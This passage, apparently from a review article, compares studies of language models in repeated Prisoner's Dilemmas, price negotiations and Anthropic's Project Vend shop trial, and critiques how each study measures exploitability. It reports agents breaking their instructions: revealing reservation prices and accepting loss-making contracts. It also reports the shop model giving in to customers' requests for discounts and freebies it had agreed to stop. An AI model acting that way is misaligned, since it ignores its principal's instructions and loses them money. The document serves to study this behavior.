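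Those ten games include four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, several public-goods games and a problem about whether to go to a crowded bar, so the headline rates average over quite different choices. The Prisoner's Dilemmas also differ from one another. In the harshest version, a betrayal earns 7 points, and two players who take turns betraying each other average 3.5, compared with 3 for steady cooperation, so a player who cooperates after a defection may be taking turns rather than conceding.

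The conditional rates are more informative about exploitation. The last two columns of the table below use each model's rates to estimate the average score per round in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma for an opponent who always cooperates and for one who always defects.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After cooperation | After defection | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
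| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% | 1.45 | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |
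| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |

All 25 models forgave fewer than one in four defections, and a constant defector would score well under the 3 points for mutual cooperation against any of them. The most cooperative model is also among the hardest to exploit. Ranking the models' exploitability by their overall cooperation would get the order badly wrong.

Ministral 14B, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B each forgave more than 20% of defections, and an opponent would do better against them by always defecting than by always cooperating. The three models come from different developers, and DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model. These figures pool all ten games and every opponent, so a model's rate against a constant defector could differ. In a supplementary chart, Anthropic's larger models cooperate fully with an unconditional cooperator and far less with a constant defector, as their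 pooled rates would suggest.

Affonso sorts the models into four types. Strict reciprocators, which include the Claude models, return cooperation and rarely forgive. Grudge-holders, all from the Gemini 3 family, return cooperation and forgive less than 3% of defections. Unconditional defectors (GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) hardly respond to the opponent. Llama 3.3 70B is the only anti-reciprocator, cooperating more after a defection than after cooperation. Eight of the 25 models fit none of these types, and the supplement classifies them as "moderate" or "weak" reciprocators. The boundaries between types are also imprecise. For example, GPT-4.1 forgave 1.5% of defections, which meets the paper's definition of a grudge-holder, but the table lists it as a strict reciprocator.

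Affonso argues that any counterpart could exploit Llama 3.3 70B by learning to defect. Counterparts do have an incentive to defect, but they would earn an estimated 1.89 points a round, less than they would from mutual cooperation. The model's main failing is that it is a poor partner for cooperation. Oddly, it cooperated more after betrayal, as did the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the SODE tests.

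### Developers, generations and unequal opponents

Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Affonso reports a 33-fold fall, but that compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano; between the Minis the fall is eightfold. Cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. The larger models do not clearly follow either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of cases, up from 23.0% for GPT-5.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in 35.7%, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

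Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than size, reasoning ability or generation. This holds best for Anthropic, whose four larger models all have cooperation rates between 69.0% and 71.5%. OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Both ranges are much wider than the gap between the two companies' averages (28.3% and 32.2%). In a separate analysis of the wording of the models' explanations, Anthropic's models again clustered together. Once Affonso removed them, two models from the same developer were no more alike than two from different developers.

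The comparison between large and small models is also skewed because the two groups faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other and the fixed programs, five times per pairing. The nine larger models played only the fixed programs, once per game and opponent. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. If Haiku had faced the same mix of situations as Opus and kept its own cooperation rate in each, it would have cooperated in about 51% of later rounds instead of 37%. Opus cooperated in 68%. Nearly half of the apparent gap between the two therefore comes from what their opponents did. The models caused some of that themselves, since cooperating with a tit-for-tat opponent keeps it cooperating, but the raw rates cannot separate this influence from the effect of having different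 opponents.

### Cooperating in the last round

Affonso's prompts told the models that the tenth round of each game was the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47% to 1.5%. Anthropic's models also differed from each other, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 61% to 32%.

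Opus's 57% cooperation rate in the final round probably reflects consistent treatment of each opponent, not indecision or a response to the game ending. The rate was almost the same in round nine (56%), and its decline from 100% in round one began as soon as hostile opponents defected. A player using tit-for-tat against the same programs would show a similar decline.

Affonso interprets this as the model valuing cooperation for its own sake, though he accepts that the model may simply not reason backwards from the end. He claims that only this kind of cooperation "is robust to endgame exploitation". It protects the model's partner from a betrayal in round ten, but leaves the model itself open to one. An opponent that cooperates nine times and then defects leaves the model with 27 points, one fewer than if the model had also defected in the last round. None of Affonso's thirteen fixed programs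 waits until the last round to defect, so his experiment did not test this attack.

A model that cooperates until its opponent defects in the last round is no more exposed than tit-for-tat. This is not passive compliance, because the model has seen only cooperation and has no exploitation to respond to. A better test would add the last-round defector to the panel and then play a second match with the record of the first still in the prompt. A model that kept cooperating to the end with the same opponent, match after match, would be closer to passive.

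### Rules that hold up for one round

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described a single previous round to each model and asked what it would do next, rather than watching matches. They asked 50 times for each possible outcome of that round. The answers give a complete rule of play, which can be used to calculate the model's results against opponents it has never played.

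Four of the five models always defected after being exploited, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 37 times out of 50. All five appear responsive to defection when measured by the conditional cooperation drop, but they differed in what they did after mutual defection. The last two columns below give the results of a long match against a constant defector, calculated from the rules with the same steady-state arithmetic used for the extortioners.

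| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after mutual defection | Cooperation with a constant defector | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 43% | 2.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 30% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% | 1.00 |

Claude's rule is called Forgiver. Against a constant defector, it alternates between retaliating and cooperating for the whole match, and loses each round in which it cooperates. It does this despite scoring a perfect 1.0 on the conditional cooperation drop. GPT-5's rule was close to Forgiver and would do about the same.

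Whether this counts as exploitable depends on whether we measure the defector's gain or the model's loss. The defector averages the same score it would have earned from mutual cooperation, so it gains nothing in an endless match, and Pal and colleagues find that all five rules are equilibria there. If the match has even a 1% chance of ending after each round, Claude's rule is no longer an equilibrium, because the defector gains slightly by collecting its 5 points before the first punishment. The model averages half a point a round when it could have had 1.

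These rules would be alarming if the models followed them in real matches, but a model that sees one round cannot know that the same thing has happened ten times before. When Pal and colleagues showed two rounds, Claude became sterner, and defected even after mutual cooperation if it had been exploited the round before that. Llama became more lenient and, in one passage of the paper, cooperates unless it has been exploited twice running. An opponent that betrayed such a player every second round would average 4 points. (The same paragraph also lists Llama among the models that always defect after exploitation, which looks like a slip for Gemini, since the lenient version fits the paper's finding that Llama's two-round rule is not an equilibrium.)

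Small additions to the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. Llama stopped forgiving once the prompt gave a probability that the game would end, even if it was only 1%, while Claude kept to the Forgiver strategy at 50%. When told to maximise their own points, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected almost constantly, which matters when comparing these results with experiments that include such an instruction by default.

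Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other for ten rounds. When the prompt announced the length, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and no model defected earlier. In calculated tournaments among the five models' rules, Claude's won 12 of 15. Both results are weak evidence about resistance to exploitation, because these five almost always open with cooperation and return it, and the field included no persistent defector.

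### Strategies written in advance

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write strategies rather than play directly. Each model was told to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and turned its strategies into computer programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds. Simulated populations of twelve then evolved, with higher-scoring attitudes more likely to spread, until one attitude had taken over. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

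These results show which programs a model can write well, and the programs cooperate partly because the models were instructed to make them cooperative. Even so, with the standard prompt, that instruction did not produce programs that passively accepted defection. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative programs cooperated with its aggressive ones 29.8% of the time and received cooperation 29.7% of the time. The two rates were just as close for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini, as expected from tit-for-tat and similar strategies.

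Cooperative programs were less protected against aggressive ones when the prompt described the game as an everyday situation, such as a trade negotiation. With these prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative programs averaged 0.99 points against aggressive programs, which averaged 1.80. Claude's averaged 1.51 to their opponents' 1.92, and GPT-5.4 Mini's showed no gap. Aggressive strategies also won more often in all twelve combinations when 10% of moves were randomly flipped.

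Zúñiga Bolívar ranks GPT-5.4 Mini as the most cooperative of the four models and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the most aggressive, and reports that the developer correlated most strongly with the outcome. Zúñiga Bolívar interprets this correlation cautiously because each developer's model also wrote the code, and the two Google models sometimes differed more from each other than from other developers' models.

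### Where the studies disagree

The results conflict most for Llama 3.3 70B. In Pal and colleagues' experiment it cooperated every time after mutual cooperation, but in Affonso's it cooperated after only 14.3% of its opponents' cooperative moves. Pal and colleagues kept the option names fixed, showed one round of history, asked for a single letter and used settings that make output nearly deterministic. Affonso showed the full history, announced the game's length, pooled ten games, sampled more randomly and varied the letters and their order. Judging by his supplement, the letter for cooperation may have changed between rounds. If so, a model that copied letters from the history would appear to reward defection. Running Llama 3.3 with both prompts against the same opponent would show whether the anti-reciprocal pattern comes from the model itself.

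Other disagreements between studies shrink once the exact model is named. GPT-5 cooperated until the last round in Pal and colleagues' study, while GPT-5 Mini and Nano defected from the first round in Affonso's, so the smallest models should not be taken to represent the whole generation. In the evolutionary work, Google's models behaved in a hostile way and OpenAI's in a friendly way, but this contrast reverses when Gemini 3 Flash is compared with GPT-5 Nano.

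The tournament against 240 strategies in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The paper does not name the models that played, and its table of traits covers the classical strategies but no language model. Its comparison with people, based on ten human players, describes the models as slower to adapt to a change of strategy in one place and faster in another. More seriously, the paper reports that the model cooperated in 81.4% of rounds against fixed opponents and averaged 4.25 points, but a player that cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 under the stated payoffs.

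Together, the better-documented studies count against passive compliance as a general trait. Two models in the 2023 tests always cooperated with an opponent that always defected, and Llama 2 did so again when it had a long history to read. Later models show partial weaknesses that depend on the particular combination of model and prompt. The newest systems in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three now have successors. Rates changed so much between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 that none of the rates reported here can substitute for testing a successor.

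A model's record in these games may not predict how it bargains either. Affonso reports that cooperative models do not demand less when dividing a sum. His evidence is weak, because the demands he cites come from model-against-model matches that did not include the most cooperative models. Elsewhere in the same paper, he reports demands of 32% to 41% of the sum from Anthropic's models and higher demands from OpenAI's newest models.

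## Concessions in price negotiation

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can see every defection and know how much it lowers their payoff. A low offer in a price negotiation is harder to interpret, because it may be an attempt at exploitation or the most the buyer can afford. To tell which, a tester has to set each side's reservation price in advance. Affonso's bargaining results suggested that testing a model on games like the Prisoner's Dilemma can't replace testing it in price negotiations.

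### What to record

Suppose the seller of a house should accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer should pay no more than $235,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the $10,000 between the two limits is the surplus they have to divide. The buyer's share of it is:

buyer's share = (buyer's reservation price − final price) ÷ (buyer's reservation price − seller's reservation price)

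The seller gets the rest. Here is a short negotiation between the two, in thousands of dollars.

| Round | Buyer offers | Seller replies | Seller's concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 | 240 | – |
| 2 | 222 | 236 | 4 |
| 3 | 224 | 233 | 3 |
| 4 | 224 | 229 | 4 |
| 5 | 226 | accepts 226 | 3 |

At $226,000, the buyer's share is 9,000 ÷ 10,000, or 90%. The seller's concessions help show whether passivity contributed to this poor result. The seller lowered its price by $4,000 each time the buyer had repeated its last offer, and by $3,000 each time the buyer had raised it. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives a score of −$1,000, so the seller conceded slightly more when it got nothing in return. A seller that adjusted to the buyer's behaviour would have a positive score. This score is the bargaining equivalent of the conditional cooperation drop. Estimating it takes many negotiations,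 partly because sellers may also concede more as a deadline approaches.

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, track concessions in a refund dispute. Their buyer starts by demanding a full refund, and they plot how far the demand has dropped after each turn. Such a curve shows when an agent conceded, but a tester also needs the counterpart's offers to see whether the agent got anything in return.

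The cleanest opponent for the agent is a fixed program, with one version that responds to concessions with its own and another that keeps repeating its offer. The tester should also record any message in which the agent reveals its reservation price, and both opening offers, because the first number in a negotiation can pull the final price towards it (an effect called anchoring). In some negotiations, the buyer's maximum price should be below the seller's minimum, so that the right result is no deal.

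A tester can use these records to start explaining a poor price. A seller that keeps conceding to a buyer who never moves is passive. If the seller identifies what the buyer wants but gives it away without asking for anything in return, the problem may be weak planning. A seller that reveals or breaks a limit it was told to keep has failed to follow an instruction, perhaps because it got the arithmetic wrong.

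### Deals that close on poor terms

An agent that accepts any price within its limit can close almost every deal, but if it keeps 10% of the surplus in each, its average share across all negotiations is only about 10%. An agent that closes six deals in ten and keeps half the surplus in each averages 30%. The average share is the deal rate multiplied by the average share in completed deals, so a tester should report both factors.

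*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) does this for 13 models with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model took part in 1,800 negotiations, each over a single price, half as buyer and half as seller. Its opponent was a program with a hidden reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance. No deal was possible in a third of the negotiations. The table covers the other two thirds, and includes two simple rules that concede a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their reservation price with each offer.

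| Agent | Deals closed | Share of surplus in closed deals | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Rule conceding 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Rule conceding 1% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% |

Doubao closed more deals than any other model but had the second-lowest average share, an even split. It earned 56.6% of what a calculated reference policy would have earned from the same program, compared with 76.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

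Being firm did not help much either. The rule that barely conceded did worse than the one that conceded 30% each time. GPT-4o-mini failed to close nearly half of the possible deals and got poor terms in the rest. Zhang and colleagues sort the models' styles into five types, including holding firm near the opening offer and refusing to settle, as well as conceding quickly. Each model kept to its type whichever program it faced.

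They also found that conceding quickly and breaking a reservation price are separate failings. Doubao compromised quickly when a deal was possible but kept to its reservation price when none was. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible but sometimes went past its reservation price when none was. Neither result is direct evidence of passive compliance. Doubao lost value, but its average share does not show whether it conceded more to programs that made no concessions in return.

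### Houses sold at the seller's limit

The $225,000 and $235,000 limits come from an earlier experiment in which people negotiated over a house with an asking price of $240,000. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave four OpenAI models similar instructions and compared the results with the human data. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself 100 times, using free text in one version and only numbers in another.

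| Negotiators | Median price, free text | Seller's share | Median price, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 |

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini each negotiated against themselves, so their buyer and seller results describe the same deals. They typically settled at $225,000, the seller's limit, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. Shah and colleagues criticise the buyers for anchoring at this price, which they call a failure to assert value, but the failure is the seller's, because no buyer could get a better price from a seller that kept to its limit.

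To describe how the offers moved, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side:

offer in round *x* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *d* is the centre of the curve, *b* is half the total movement, *a* sets how abruptly the movement happens and *c* sets when. Their "burstiness" is the product of *a* and *b* after each is scaled between 0 and 1, so it is high when an agent makes large concessions quickly. Their Concession–Rigidity Index is 1 − 1.32 ÷ (*a* × number of rounds), where 1.32 ÷ *a* is the length of the steep part of the curve. In a six-round negotiation, *a* = 1 gives a steep part of 1.32 rounds and an index of 0.78, while *a* = 0.3 gives 4.4 rounds and an index of 0.27.

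This index has a misleading name. A high value means the agent made its concessions in a short burst, not that it conceded little. GPT-4o-mini's sellers scored 0.74, slightly above the human sellers' 0.72, but still sold at their limit. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers scored 0.008, which the paper describes as a sign of over-compliance, yet they paid the lowest price a seller should accept. Elsewhere the paper defines rigidity differently, as the fraction of turns in which an agent refuses to concede, which would be a better measure of firmness.

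The paper describes its "anchors" as opening offers, but the median anchor was $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for sellers. Buyers don't normally open above the seller's price, so these figures are more likely the centres of the fitted curves. A tester should publish the raw offers.

Even so, GPT-4.1-mini comes close to passive compliance. Its buyers had a burstiness of 0.18, compared with 0.39 for human buyers. Its sellers had a burstiness of 0.47, close to the 0.51 of human sellers. The sellers apparently made sharp concessions to buyers that moved very little. Testing the same sellers against a program that never moved would show whether they ignored the buyer's behavior.

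Some sellers also revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. This costs the seller money, because a buyer who knows the seller's limit has little reason to offer more. But it does not fully explain the prices. Shah and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often did this in the free-text version. GPT-4.1-nano still sold at $228,500, while GPT-4o-mini, which is not on that list, sold for less, at $225,000.

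Another experiment makes a general tendency to concede even less likely. Shah and colleagues told the agents about each side's alternatives and time pressure, in six combinations. When the prompt also described the house and comparable properties, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was between $230,000 and $233,800. Without that description, it was $225,000 in all six. With the description, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 in four of the six, including the one that favored the buyer, where the seller still took the entire surplus. A general tendency to please the other side would not explain why describing the property changed which side did better. A better explanation is that the models fix on whichever numbers stand out.

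### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation more directly. Two agents negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery time, down payment and warranty. Each side valued the terms differently, so both could gain if each conceded the terms it valued least. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba whose reasoning the researchers could read.

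Agents that received information identified the other side's priorities early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably help them. When both sides were informed, their combined score rose slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148 (the maximum for each side is 1). Whenever either side received information, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell. This was clearest when only the seller was informed, and the seller largely conceded what it knew the buyer wanted.

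Concession toward the counterparty adds up how far an offer moves in directions that the agent believes the other side prefers. Own gain averages how far the same offer moves in the agent's favour on its top priorities. Suppose a seller's three priorities are price, down payment and trade-in value, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The seller lowers the price by 0.2 because it thinks the buyer wants that, raises the down payment by 0.1 and leaves the trade-in value unchanged. Its concession is 0.2 and its own gain is (−0.2 + 0.1 + 0) ÷ 3, or about −0.03. A good trade would make both numbers positive, for example by offering faster delivery in return for a larger down payment.

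Agents often made concessions without getting anything in return. Final agreements also depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the two sides valued. When Cosentino and colleagues required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer, individual turns looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

Anchoring is an alternative to the idea that models concede because they are agreeable. The informed seller's behaviour fits either explanation, since a seller eager to please would also use the information to please the buyer. But the informed buyer did not become more generous, and an anchor can hurt either side, depending on who names a price first and how extreme it is. Agreeableness alone would not predict either result. A tester could compare the two explanations by assigning the opening price at random. If the seller's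 losses disappeared when the opening price was high, anchoring would account for most of them.

Each agent's walk-away point in the experiment was the worst contract in its permitted range, so almost any permitted deal counted as acceptable. The results show that agents missed good trades, but the experiment could not test whether they would accept terms they should refuse.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some models do better when the information is exact. They first gave agents the best possible estimate of the program's reservation price, urgency and stance, and then the true values. For Claude Opus 4.7, the estimate closed only 1% of the gap to the reference policy. With the true values, it beat the reference, which is possible because the reference is approximate. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even with the true values. GPT-4o-mini's weakness was planning, since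 it could not use what it knew to get a better price. Claude Opus 4.7 could do this, at least with only one price to negotiate, but had trouble deciding what to do while it was still uncertain.

### Friendly messages and disagreeable agents

There is also some evidence for agreeableness. Zhang and colleagues compared programs whose messages hinted at their bargaining stance with matching programs whose messages gave little away. The wording never changed a program's offers, yet all 13 models kept 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less of the surplus when the messages carried hints. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led the models to concede too much and pressure made them behave erratically.

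The hints do make models negotiate worse, but this effect does not explain which models negotiate badly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average share in the benchmark and was tied for the largest loss from the hints, while GPT-5.4 had the smallest loss and came third from last. When Zhang and colleagues retested eleven models with real product prices from Amazon, the effect shrank in all of them, by a median of 4 points.

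Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, changed the agents' personalities instead. Their agents bargained over consumer products and could make an offer, accept one or end the negotiation. One prompt described the agent as kind, cooperative and trusting, and another used opposite adjectives such as "selfish", "cold" and "harsh". A milder version of the second prompt replaced the hostile words with instructions to be direct and sceptical of consensus. The table gives the percentage of 100 negotiations that ended in agreement.

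| Model | No personality | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Direct and sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |

(The paper gives Claude's rate without a personality as 40% in another table.)

To test whether disagreeable agents were negotiating or simply treating the prompt as an order to refuse, Keluskar and colleagues added a control in which agents had no personality but were told to keep making proposals and never accept. They then counted how often agents moved away from their opening offer. GPT-4o did so in 95% of negotiations with neither a personality nor this order, 90% when disagreeable and 63% under the order. Claude did so in 36% of negotiations when disagreeable and in none under the order, because it ended every negotiation on the first turn.

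The disagreeable agents kept negotiating but rarely accepted, and simply instructing agents to refuse did not reproduce this behaviour. This pattern fits GPT-4o best. DeepSeek moved from its opening offer in 88% of negotiations without a personality but only 47% when disagreeable, so the prompt made it less likely to change its offer as well as less likely to accept one.

These results show that a personality prompt can strongly affect the decision to accept, but not that models normally accept too easily. Without a personality prompt, none of the three models agreed in more than 40% of negotiations, and the main outcome, the agreement rate, does not measure which side got the better price. A disagreeable agent that turns down a good offer also loses value. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites research suggesting that agreeableness is a handicap for people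 mainly when one side's gain is the other's loss.

In the bargaining tasks, the agreeable prompt nearly doubled the agreement rates of GPT-4o and Claude. This contradicts the explanation Keluskar and colleagues suggest, that training has already made these models about as agreeable as they can be, so a prompt asking for more has little effect. Their explanation may still hold for their coding and research tasks.

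Grok-3 is the most extreme case in the other direction. It never reached agreement in any condition, though without an assigned personality it moved from its opening offer 94% of the time. Measuring concessions alone would therefore not have revealed its failure to reach agreement.

### Contracts that lose money

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the clearest case of agents accepting terms they should refuse. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The seller's cost was $30 a unit and the buyer could resell each unit for $60, but only the buyer knew whether demand was likely to be high or low. Liang and Xu prompted both agents to reject any contract that would lose them money, but deliberately left out the approval checks that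 companies use with purchasing agents.

The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available surplus. In self-play, however, the oldest and weakest model from each company accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the best models. Within the weakest tier, the rates were 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only reasoning model of the three.

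Liang and Xu classify 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts as errors by the buyer, which paid more than its expected revenue. In the other 29, the seller accepted less than its costs. The buyer had the harder calculation because it had to account for uncertain demand. Suppose demand averages 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10. A buyer that orders 40 units and assumes it will sell them all expects $2,400 in revenue. But it will sell fewer when demand is low and cannot sell more when demand is high, so on average it sells about 36 units and brings in about $2,160. If it pays $2,300 for the order, it expects a profit of $100 but will lose about $140 on average.

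Liang and Xu describe this only as a failure to carry out an explicit rule, since an agent might have miscalculated, forgotten to check or ignored the instruction. Results from TERMS-Bench help distinguish between these explanations. In its 600 negotiations where no deal was possible, GPT-4o-mini never agreed to one. The same model that accepted a losing contract more than a third of the time could therefore refuse a bad price when it only had to compare the offer with a single stated number. Poor calculation explains this contrast better than a general inability to refuse. A counterpart could still exploit this weakness by learning to propose contracts that look profitable but are not.

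When each model negotiated with itself, buyers received an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The most extreme case was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose buyers took 91.4%. It made almost no loss-making deals, so it followed its instructions but still sold cheaply. Against the best models from OpenAI and Google, it kept 27.3% as a seller but about 60% as a buyer, whereas a generally agreeable model should concede in both roles.

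Liang and Xu argue that if training on human preferences made models favour buyers, all three companies' models should lean the same way, and they don't. This counts against a uniform effect of such training, but each company's own training may still have shaped its models differently, which the experiment was not designed to test.

Stronger models were also more patient than weaker ones. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it earned $931 on average, and when the roles were reversed, GPT-5-mini earned $680. GPT-5.2 held out about 0.4 rounds longer as a seller. Waiting led to the better result here, but counting completed deals would not show this because all of these negotiations ended in agreement.

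### Meeting in the middle

All nine models in Liang and Xu's experiment split the surplus more equally than theory predicts. The prompts stated how much value each side lost with every round of delay, and in theory the side that loses less by waiting should get most of the surplus. When the seller had this advantage, the buyer's theoretical share was about 13%, but buyers got 40.2%. When the buyer had it, the theoretical share was about 91%, but buyers got 70.9%. The side with the advantage did not use it fully, which costs its principal money, but the weaker side gained without exploiting anyone.

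An even split can also leave both sides worse off. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent got 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and the second had the opposite preferences. The agents score 200 points each if they each take all of the good they prefer, but 150 each if they split both goods in half, which is 75% of the best total.

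In free conversation, two small Llama models achieved 75.3% and 76.1% of the best total when they reached a deal. These averages are close to what an even split would give, but they don't show how many negotiations ended in one. With a fixed format for offers, Llama 4 Scout improved to 83.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 75.8%. Each figure comes from 30 attempts or fewer.

Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that the agents conceded too early, perhaps because of sycophancy, but they acknowledge that their experiments do not test this. Their efficiency figures cannot support it either, because two agents that split everything in half lose 50 points each without either taking advantage of the other. Those agents missed a trade, which points to weak planning. To detect early concession, the experiment would have to record each agent's offers and check whether one kept conceding while the other held its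 position.

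## Language-model agents in shops and markets

In the bargaining experiments, researchers set each side's reservation price. An agent that runs a shop has to use what it paid for its stock to work out the lowest price it should accept, and a customer it turns down can come back the next day with a new argument. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes what happened when the company had one of its models run a shop.

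### A month of running a shop

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees writing to it on the messaging service Slack. Its prompt instructed it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email its wholesaler and keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once. Andon Labs, an AI safety company that ran the trial with Anthropic, restocked the shelves and, without telling the model, played the wholesaler.

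The shop lost money, and its net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost. Employees also talked it into issuing discount codes, which many other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

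One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would drop discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Agreeing did no harm, because the employee was right. Offering the discounts again is closer to passive compliance, since the agent had discussed the problem and then gave in to the same customers.

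Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests, but also blames missing tools and weak memory. Some of Claudius's mistakes do not fit the first explanation. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. The six-pack costs $15 online, so accepting would have pleased the customer and earned the shop up to $85. Claudius also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that staff could get it free from the fridge next to the shop. Claudius was able to refuse requests, and did so when customers ordered sensitive items.

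### Auditing the sales

To find out how much a shop loses by conceding, an auditor needs the cost of each item, the price the agent first quoted and the price the customer paid:

profit = (first quote − cost) − (first quote − price paid)

The first bracket is the margin the agent planned to make, and the second is what it conceded. Here are three invented sales.

| Sale | Cost | First quote | Price paid | Planned margin | Conceded | Profit |
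|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, no bargaining | $60 | $50 | $50 | −$10 | $0 | −$10 |
| Cube, customer asks for a discount | $60 | $80 | $55 | $20 | $25 | −$5 |
| Chips, given away on request | $2 | $3 | $0 | $1 | $3 | −$2 |

The first sale lost the most money, although the customer never bargained. The agent in that sale needed to check its costs. The other two sales lost money through concessions.

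For each concession, the auditor should log the message that led to it and anything the customer offered in return. A discount may be good business if the customer is placing a bulk order, but probably isn't if the customer only mentioned that a colleague got one. The log also has to include the requests the agent refused, because the number of discounts will fall if customers stop asking.

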